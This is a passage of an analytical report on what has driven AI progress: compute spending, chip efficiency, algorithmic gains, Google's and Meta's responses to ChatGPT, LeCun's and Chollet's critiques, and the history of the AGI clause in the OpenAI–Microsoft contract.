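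They did find that when loss fell on the training text, it fell in step on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia. This is evidence that the models improved broadly at predicting text. But an agent that must finish a week's work also needs to notice its mistakes and recover from them, and no one has shown that reaching a particular loss is enough for that.

Later progress also shows that ability can rise for reasons other than scale. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a collection of current estimates updated in November 2026, reports that the top score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length. Models without that training had gained 6 points a year. Compute for the largest language models did not start growing correspondingly faster at that point, so a change in how developers trained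 and used the models more likely explains the faster gains. A formula for next-token error would not have predicted that change.

### How much of the growth was money?

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On Epoch's figures, the cost of a training run has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and computing performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, which is close to five given that the estimates cover slightly different periods. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the growth are best compared using logarithms, which attribute about three-quarters to higher spending and a quarter to better value in chips.

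Epoch's older breakdown by physical cause supports the same conclusion. Since 2018 the number of chips in a leading training run has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. More chips therefore account for about 40% of the growth in computing power, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Longer runs are partly a form of spending, because a company that commits its chips to a run for six months can't use them for anything else.

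If a company had kept its spending on each training run flat for five years, its compute per run would have grown only as fast as chips improved, by a factor of 1.49 a year, or about 7.3 over the whole period. The last column of the table applies Hoffmann's exponents and assumes no improvement in methods.

| Over five years | Growth in compute | Cut in reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the actual rate | 3,125 times | 71% |
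| Flat spending, better chips only | 7 times | 26% |
| Same chip budget, with longer runs as well | 40 times | 43% |

At the actual rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 15 months. The bottom row is generous, because run length has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which can't continue for long. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer who waited could start with better chips and methods. A company could therefore keep lengthening its runs at that rate for the full five years only if they began at less than about seven weeks.

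The chip figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that value for money improved by 36% to 66% a year, or 5-fold to 13-fold over five years. Value hardly improved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year, so the average may be a poor guide to 2019–2023. Chips would also have developed differently if nobody had increased spending. Nvidia would have had less revenue for new designs, although weaker demand might also have forced it to accept lower margins. Even assuming a 13-fold gain, the actual growth in compute was more than 200 times what flat spending would have allowed.

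That growth has continued well beyond Microsoft's investment. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on compute is now tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. This spending includes serving customers as well as training.

### Better methods, and whether they need scale

A company with a flat budget could still use better methods, and these may matter a great deal. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. The compute used in training grew about 10 million-fold in roughly the same period. Taking logarithms again, compute accounts for a little over 60% of the combined growth and methods for the rest. Epoch similarly puts scale's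 share at about two-thirds.

If methods had improved at that pace regardless of spending, the case for a large budget would be weaker. Five years of better methods would have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 180. With better chips as well, a company that kept its spending flat would have the equivalent of about 1,300 times its original compute, which would cut reducible error by 67% according to the rough calculation used in the table. With the same methods and the actual growth in compute, the cut would be 87%.

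This calculation assumes that the gains from better methods are available at any scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that most of them probably are not. The team started with a small modern language model, replaced its improvements with older techniques, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the change to a new type of network, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the effects of several improvements must have overlapped. Even with generous allowances for things the team did not test, such as better data, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

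Gundlach and colleagues then compared two types of network at different sizes. The LSTM, the standard design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, can refer directly to any earlier token. Its advantage increased with compute. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The researchers extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute and estimated that an LSTM would need 352 times as much. Changing from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's contributed another factor of 3.7, and this gain also grows with scale.

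Their reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, against the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For someone training very small models, methods might have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give.

On this account, part of what looked like steady invention was one 2017 invention, the Transformer, becoming more valuable as companies gave it more compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. A series of ever-larger modern Transformers appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as a plain Transformer, with no yearly progress. A company that already used Transformers and then froze its budget could not have expected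 anything like the 180-fold gain.

These numbers are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and the estimate of 352 depends on extending a trend far beyond the data. The researchers did not test different training data, and they stopped at 2023, before reasoning models became important. Ho and colleagues had also looked for methods whose benefits change with scale and found the effect negligible. But they used historical models, in which later dates, better methods and larger budgets went together, so the causes are hard to separate. Controlled experiments separate them better, so Gundlach's general conclusion is more convincing than the exact percentages.

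*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large models but suggests another possible reason, that researchers developed methods for large models because companies were increasing compute. If budgets had stayed flat, they might have looked for methods that worked well on small models. Past experiments can't show what they would have found. However, methods like the Transformer can look unremarkable in small tests, so a laboratory without a large computer might have overlooked the next such method.

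### Would someone else have paid?

Microsoft's money bought most of the growth in compute, but another company could have provided it. Amazon had subsidised OpenAI in 2016, and Google had hosted its Dota work. DeepMind had trained two versions of its Go-playing program AlphaGo with so much compute that Epoch leaves them out when it estimates the trend in compute. Scott's email is also evidence that large-scale language research did not depend on Microsoft, since its main point was that Google was years ahead.

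Epoch's data support this view. The compute used to train notable AI models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, with no clear acceleration, although the data can't exclude one. The compute used for Google DeepMind's largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2012, and Epoch's central estimate for OpenAI's since 2017 is the same. If compute had grown four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3, the largest model of March 2023 would have used 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released that month, used 2 × 10²⁵. Nine months later Google announced Gemini Ultra, which used about two and a half times as much compute as GPT-4. Google was responding to ChatGPT by then, but Epoch found that Gemini Ultra's compute was still consistent with the company's earlier growth.

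Nadella, defending Microsoft against Musk's claims, testified that it had supported OpenAI when no one else was willing to. But when OpenAI was trying to raise $500 million in late 2018, other investors had agreed to take part, including Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Microsoft's $1 billion still made up 85% of what investors contributed, so all the others together put in less than $200 million. That would have paid for useful research, though probably not for the computers OpenAI wanted. Amazon or Google might have invested instead, perhaps on stricter terms.

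Microsoft's investment probably sped up OpenAI's work considerably, and the development of the field's largest models less. If compute grows fivefold a year, a laboratory that gets its funding a year late has a fifth of the compute it would have had. That delays the field's largest models by a full year only if no rival is close behind, and Google was close behind OpenAI. The investment may have had more effect on what compute was used for. DeepMind's biggest early training runs had been for games, and the largest language models did not match the largest models elsewhere in AI in training compute until around the middle of 2020, about when GPT-3 appeared.

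Google might have scaled up its language models just as quickly without GPT-3 as an example, or it might have kept them inside Search and Gmail for years. Epoch's trend can't show which would have happened, because the data include Microsoft's spending and any spending by rivals that OpenAI's results inspired.

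## Google and Meta after ChatGPT, 2022–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red", an internal emergency, because people who could ask a chatbot might stop using Google Search. Google had been slow to release its own language models to the public. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022), which relays reporting by the New York Times, notes that Google's executives had been publicly cautious about new AI features. They had some reason for caution, since language models state falsehoods fluently and people trusted Google's answers.

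Google and Meta both had large AI laboratories and plenty of money before ChatGPT appeared. If competition hastens general AI, their records should show it, and may also show whether competition pushed two very different research programmes towards the same kind of model.

### Google's code red and the merger

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, "upended" the work of numerous groups and moved staff to new AI prototypes and products, according to the New York Times report summarised in 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. The Decoder described a broader order that required every Google service with more than a billion users to include generative AI within months.

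Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. One of Bard's first promotional answers wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a conversational model Google had first shown in 2021. At this stage the code red had hastened the release of an existing system but done little to improve it.

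In April 2023, Pichai combined Google's two AI laboratories under Demis Hassabis. They were Google Brain, where much of the work on the Transformer took place, and DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an effort to keep from falling behind. Hassabis's note to staff, which Google DeepMind (2023) published, named AGI as the eventual aim. According to The Next Web, Pichai first wanted a series of powerful models that could handle other media as well as text. These became Gemini.

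The merger probably sped up Gemini, because Brain and DeepMind had each been training large language models with their own staff and share of Google's chips. But the duplication had also been useful. DeepMind's Chinchilla work, for example, corrected OpenAI's mistaken advice on how much text to use in training. A single laboratory can still catch such mistakes, but fewer people in it have both a different plan and the computers to test it.

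By late 2025 Google's effort seemed to have worked. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals. OpenAI then declared its own code red, three years after Google's (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

Google fell behind again within months. In May 2026 it promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, then missed that date and another in July. It eventually skipped the model in favour of Gemini 4, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had neglected coding. One said it had been preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals moved ahead on coding and agents. The engineers spoke anonymously, but Google's spokesperson also acknowledged that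 the company needed to improve in those areas.

If the engineers are right, competition led Google in the wrong direction. Chatbots threatened Search, so Google worked hardest on chat. But coding tools became the basis for agents that organise files and draft documents, work that is closer to general AI than conversation is.

By August, Google's best released model was behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories, according to Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis. The same month, Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind to become its chairman and told staff that AGI felt "close at hand". Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) also reports that Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, was leaving to start a company, Discovery Loop, with several colleagues, including Oriol Vinyals.

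Google recovered quickly. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of tests in areas such as office work, coding and science. That score matched GPT-6 Astra's and was 23 points higher than that of Google's previous large model, released about seven months earlier. Google's score on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 4% to 57%.

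Part of Argon's gain came from guessing less. It answered 50% of one set of factual questions correctly, five percentage points less than its predecessor. On the rest, it usually declined to answer and gave a wrong answer only 15% of the time, so it was wrong on about 7 or 8 questions in 100. Astra answered 63% correctly but was wrong on about 19 in 100. Fewer wrong answers make a model more useful, but they do not mean it can do more kinds of work.

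Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the model's general release on 13 October. Two weeks later Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on the index with 59 (PYMNTS, *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 soon passed it with 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). In about a year Google had gone from first to sixth or seventh, back to first, and then behind Anthropic again. With several companies this close, a ranking depends heavily on who released a model most recently.

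### Secrecy at DeepMind

OpenAI could build GPT-3 on the Transformer because Google had published the design in 2017. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher from that report: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

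Former staff also said that DeepMind had held back research showing that Google's own models performed poorly, and research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Suppressing failures can be more wasteful than delaying successes, because rivals can still use a successful method they read about six months late, but may spend money repeating a failure they never hear about.

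The embargo can delay other laboratories' access to each idea by up to half a year. At the fivefold annual growth described earlier, the largest training runs more than double in size in that time. The delays can add up when one discovery depends on another, but researchers also take ideas with them when they change employers. DeepMind has tried to slow that spread too. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that some senior researchers who leave must spend a year on paid leave before they can join a rival.

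According to figures from the research firm Zeki published in Fortune (2026), Anthropic took 25% of the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's publishing rules may have made it less attractive to people who care about research. If so, the rules helped Google's rivals hire the people whose ideas the rules were meant to protect. The effect of the rules is hard to separate from other causes, since employees also mentioned burnout and the prospect of getting rich when rivals went public.

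### Meta's expensive second attempt

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, adopted AGI as a goal in January 2024. He told the technology site The Verge that he had no short definition of it and that breadth was the important part. He said the goal also helped with hiring, because many of the best researchers want to work on ambitious problems. Meta expected to have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors by the end of that year.

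Zuckerberg planned to share the results. Meta's Llama models had open weights, meaning anyone could download and adapt their parameters, though Meta did not release all the training data. Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out in April 2025. It had ranked highly on a public comparison site, but Meta had submitted a specially tuned version, different from the one developers could download.

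In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sam Altman said Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, including some at FAIR, the long-term research laboratory Yann LeCun had founded, but spared the new team building its most advanced models. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving.

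The first result of the overhaul was Muse Spark, in April 2026. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* placed it fourth on the Intelligence Index but found it weak at coding and agentic work. It was also Meta's first frontier model without open weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In July Zuckerberg said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. The remark deserves some weight because he had commercial reasons to say the opposite, but it doesn't show how fast he had expected them to advance.

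Meta's models kept improving. OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2* gives the August version 54 points, compared with 43 for the April version on the same scale. The leader, Claude Opus 5, had 61. By September the next version ranked third overall, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). A larger model, Muse Wonder Full, followed in October and scored 56, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched*.

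At the end of October, Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index. Version 5 bases 60% of the score on private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train for (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) includes the new score for Muse Wonder, the smaller of the two October models.

| Model | Previous index | Version 5 |
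|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Muse Wonder | 52 | 44 |

Muse Wonder fell from one point behind Astra to thirteen. Meta may have fitted its model too closely to the public tests, or the new selection of tasks may suit OpenAI's models better. The change affected Google as well, so it isn't evidence about Meta alone, but it shows how much a company's place among the leading companies depends on the choice of tests.

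On balance, the money did bring Meta close to the frontier. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the "ground-up overhaul" to fourteen months before the launch, and in that time Meta went from Llama 4 to models that compete with the best on at least some independent tests. Other companies came as close with less money. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in July that SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z AI had come within single digits of first place at about the same time as Meta. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored three points more than Meta's best model.

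The field as a whole benefits less than Meta does. When Meta hires a researcher from DeepMind, DeepMind loses one, and the researcher may spend months rebuilding what already existed elsewhere. New computers, by contrast, add to the total available. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Meta has also resumed sharing some of its work. Three days after announcing Muse Wonder, it released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model that it says rivals the best Chinese ones, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

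### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. He argues that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become, and that enthusiasm for them draws people and money away from methods that could.

One of his arguments is about errors that build up. Each token that an LLM writes becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that every token has the same small chance, e, of putting the answer irrecoverably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then:

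(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer stays correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer stays correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

Recent models are hard to reconcile with this calculation. Argon produces an average of 62,000 tokens for each task in the Intelligence Index. For it to stay on course half the time over that length, e would have to be about one in 90,000. More likely, many errors are recoverable, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow for. A reasoning model can check a step and discard it, and an agent that writes faulty code gets an error message and can try again.

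His argument about data has held up better. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried about 20 million bytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models of early 2024. Text also leaves out much of what everyone knows from experience, such as what happens when someone tilts a full cup.

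LeCun's byte count is open to objection because most of what the eye receives is almost identical to what it received a moment earlier, and blind children develop normal intelligence without sight. LeCun answers that this repetition is what lets a system learn structure. Blind children also touch and move things, so the objection weakens his arithmetic more than his view that intelligence needs experience of the physical world.

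LeCun wants to build world models, which predict how a situation will change and what effect an action will have. Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. His alternative, called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), leaves out such details:

1. An encoder turns the present scene into a list of numbers that summarises it.
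2. Another encoder does the same for a later scene.
3. A predictor estimates the later summary from the earlier one and, if the system is to act, from the action taken.
4. Training adjusts the networks to bring the estimate closer to the actual summary.

If the encoders gave every scene the same summary, the predictions would be perfect but useless. The training method has to prevent this by forcing the summaries to carry information. Once trained, the system can plan by trying actions in the predictor and choosing those whose predicted result comes closest to the goal.

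Meta tested the approach in V-JEPA 2, a model that LeCun's colleagues released in June 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then direct robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. Meta reported that it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is a success for planning with a world model, but it is a long way from general intelligence.

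Companies that build LLMs are also moving into the physical world. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS. This result isn't comparable with one from an unfamiliar laboratory, because a factory is more predictable. Still, the money spent on Gemini is producing robotics as well as text.

Meta, the company LeCun left, offers some evidence against his view. It compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks that its developers had targeted in the later stages of training and on tasks they had not. The new model did better on the untargeted tasks than its score on the targeted ones would have predicted, and Meta credits the larger base model. That suggests that increasing scale still broadens what a model can do. But Meta chose both sets of tasks, and a task missing from the later training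 may still resemble something in the enormous amount of data used earlier.

### Chollet's five to ten years

In June 2024, François Chollet, then a Google engineer and known for his ARC-AGI puzzles, said that OpenAI had delayed AGI by "probably like five to 10 years". Benzinga reports that he gave two reasons: OpenAI had caused frontier laboratories to stop publishing, and the hype about LLMs had drawn resources and attention away from other approaches.

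Chollet's figure of five to ten years is mainly a forecast, and he gave no calculation for it. ChatGPT was about a year and a half old when he spoke, so even if all useful research had stopped on the day of its release, the field would have lost only a year and a half. Most of the loss would have to come later, because students never learned other methods and some ideas went unfunded.

His complaint about secrecy is well founded. OpenAI withheld the design and size of GPT-4 in 2023, and DeepMind's embargo followed. But one important secret lasted only a few months. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, and published its weights and training method. Rivals who knew that something was possible, and roughly what it looked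 like, could work out much of the rest. Other secrets may have lasted longer, but outsiders are unlikely to know about them.

### Has AI research narrowed?

Chollet's complaint about attention is harder to test, because the best-known studies end before ChatGPT. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that 21% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Universities could not afford the computers needed to build such models, and many researchers who might have pursued other ideas had gone to work for companies.

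Although more industry research does not necessarily mean fewer ideas, *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) analysed the text of AI papers posted online and found that the variety of topics had recently stopped growing. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones and had more influence. Company researchers also specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, at the expense of other methods.

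This supports Chollet's worry but weakens his explanation. The narrowing was visible by 2020, so ChatGPT can't have started it. The narrowing was also towards deep learning in general, which includes LeCun's world models, while Chollet wants to combine deep learning with programs that a computer searches for and assembles. These results would hardly have shown a shift within deep learning from games and vision to language.

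Industry's role has since grown further. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, although universities still produced the most highly cited research. According to Zeki's 2026 figures, three-fifths of the people who left DeepMind went to three companies that build LLMs. Meta cut long-term research while hiring people to build Muse.

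Some people inside the LLM companies share the concern. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company in January 2026. According to Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, he believes the industry is stuck in a local optimum, where each small change to the current method makes it worse, so nobody tries the large change that might lead to something better. Tworek helped create the last major change of method, so his criticism is more credible than that of someone who had always disliked LLMs.

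Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, disagrees. In an interview for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he described pre-training, post-training and reasoning as the ingredients of further progress. If he is right, concentrating on them is sensible and the narrowing does little harm.

Reasoning models are the best counterexample to the claim that LLM companies stopped looking for new ideas. They go beyond the systems that Chollet and LeCun first criticised because they can use more computation on harder problems, and OpenAI developed them during the boom that was supposedly holding research back. When its model o3 did well on the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024, Chollet called it a surprising and important advance. LeCun can fairly answer that their training works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can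 check the result, and that no such check exists for a household robot.

Revenue from LLMs pays for only part of the work on alternatives to them. Advertising paid for much of the research at Google and Meta, including V-JEPA 2, long before either earned much from language models. OpenAI, which depends on LLM revenue, cancelled its video generator when computing power ran short. Investors excited by AI have done more than LLM revenue to support alternatives. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models, and Chollet co-founded a laboratory called Ndea in 2025 to pursue his own approach. Google is investing in Discovery Loop.

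These sums are small compared with the spending on LLMs. Meta paid about fourteen times as much for its share of Scale AI as AMI Labs raised. But without the success of LLMs, LeCun would probably have found it much harder to raise a billion dollars for a company with no product. Enthusiasm for language models has clearly narrowed what the largest companies work on. Whether it has delayed general AI depends mostly on whether they chose the right method. For the delay to reach five to ten years, they would have to have chosen badly, and the better-funded outsiders would have to fail to correct the mistake for a long time.

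## The AGI clause in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract, 2019–2026

For almost seven years, some of Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI depended on whether AGI existed. The two companies therefore needed a short definition of AGI, although Mark Zuckerberg could make it Meta's goal without one. OpenAI and Microsoft changed the contract's terms three times, and each change affected who would profit from saying that AGI had arrived.

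### 2019: OpenAI's board decides

When Microsoft first invested, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts with that phrase. OpenAI later explained that its board would determine when it had attained AGI and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system (quoted in Fortune, 2024). If the board had declared AGI, Microsoft would therefore have lost access to future models.

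The contract stayed secret until Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies came to trial in 2026. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short news item from the trial. OpenAI's charter has almost the same definition but refers to "systems", so several specialised programs might meet it together, while the contract seems to require a single system. Both definitions leave open whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages.

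The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI, because it could then keep its most valuable technology or sell it to someone else, and gave Microsoft a reason to deny it. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives nevertheless had few reservations about the clause in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, was similarly relaxed about OpenAI's cap on investors' profits. In an email that GeekWire found among the court documents, she noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining".

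OpenAI also had good reasons not to use the clause. It depended on Microsoft for computers and further investment, and a declaration would probably have led to a lawsuit. But the threat of a declaration could still be useful to OpenAI even if it never made one. By 2025 Microsoft was worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025).

### 2023: $100 billion in profit

In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a different test in 2023. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive. OpenAI put this total at about $100 billion in documents it had given to investors.

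The test makes sense as protection for an investor, because OpenAI could not end Microsoft's access until OpenAI's technology was capable of repaying its early backers in full. OpenAI still stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft from denying it, but OpenAI now also needed a very profitable business. It was a long way from having one, with revenue of $2 billion in 2023 and a little over $20 billion in 2025. At the 2025 rate, it would have needed almost five years to take in $100 billion, even with no expenses. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion for its return on OpenAI. The $92 billion and $100 billion figures may not measure the same thing, but both are estimates of what investors could earn.

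Profit is a poor measure of general ability because it also depends on costs, customers and competitors. A program that could only choose which advertisement to show each visitor to a website would reach the threshold in ten years if it added $10 billion a year to a large internet company's profits. A system that could do any office job as well as a person would never make a profit if it used $80,000 worth of computing to do work for which employers would pay $80,000. A system that cost less to run could also miss the threshold if several rivals released equally good ones and competition pushed the price down to the running cost.

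The words "able to generate" could allow OpenAI to declare AGI before earning the money, but then someone would have to forecast what the system could earn.

The $100 billion threshold for ending Microsoft's access is also small compared with what general AI might be worth if OpenAI's most ambitious promises came true. In 2023 the finance columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board paying investors their capped return, parting ways with them, and using a benign superintelligence to create a world in which nobody needed Microsoft's products.

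### October 2025: a panel checks the declaration

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue a social purpose as well as profit. The 2019 agreement gave Microsoft the right to approve such a change, and a funding round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of the year. This put Microsoft in a strong position to renegotiate the AGI clause.

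Under the new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published on 28 October, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe their test. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but did not repeat the definition. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the panel would examine what a system could do or how much money it could make.

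OpenAI still had more to gain from a declaration. Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft would also have lost access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it could otherwise keep until 2030. But it would have kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, so it had less reason to fear a declaration than before.

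Microsoft now also had a reason to welcome an AGI declaration. It owned about 27% of the restructured company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. If the panel's verdict had raised OpenAI's value by 10%, Microsoft would have gained about $13.5 billion on paper, which might have made up for some of the lost payments. But under the announced terms, only OpenAI could start the panel's review.

Under the agreement, Microsoft could also "now independently pursue AGI", which implies that earlier terms had restricted it. If so, the contract had held back one of the few companies rich enough to compete with OpenAI. Microsoft still faced limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared, though these limits were well above what developers used for the leading models of the time. By June 2026 Microsoft had released seven models of its own for tasks such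 as coding and image editing. It might have built them sooner without the earlier restrictions, but in 2019 its executives had thought it was years behind Google.

### April 2026: the clause disappears

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced another agreement. It replaced the conditions that depended on AGI with fixed dates.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, non-exclusive |
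| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models through Azure | None |
| Where OpenAI could sell access to its models for use in other software | Mainly Azure until AGI | Any cloud provider |

OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI. It says the payments to Microsoft will continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause no longer applies. Neither company could now gain or lose a licence or payment by declaring or denying AGI.

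The companies dropped the clause for commercial reasons, not because they had settled what AGI was. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, relaying The Information, identifies the immediate cause as OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would break the existing contract. According to Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious*, Microsoft had reportedly considered legal action in March over Amazon's $50 billion deal with OpenAI. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, wrote in a leaked memo that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". The new terms let OpenAI sell elsewhere and limited its payments to Microsoft. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in return for payments that OpenAI could no longer end early by declaring AGI.

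The terms do not appear to have changed again in July. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported on 28 July that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but he lists the April terms. 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, a Chinese business report published on 7 August, dates the latest update to April. Malik's article was probably a late report of the April agreement.

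### Does the term mainly serve people raising money?

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that "AGI" is a vague term whose main use is to attract capital. Their argument is strongest on broken promises. A company that promises a machine able to do almost any work can justify almost any expense, because the possible reward is so large. If the company never says exactly what the machine must do, investors can't easily show that it has failed, and it can announce success when that suits it.

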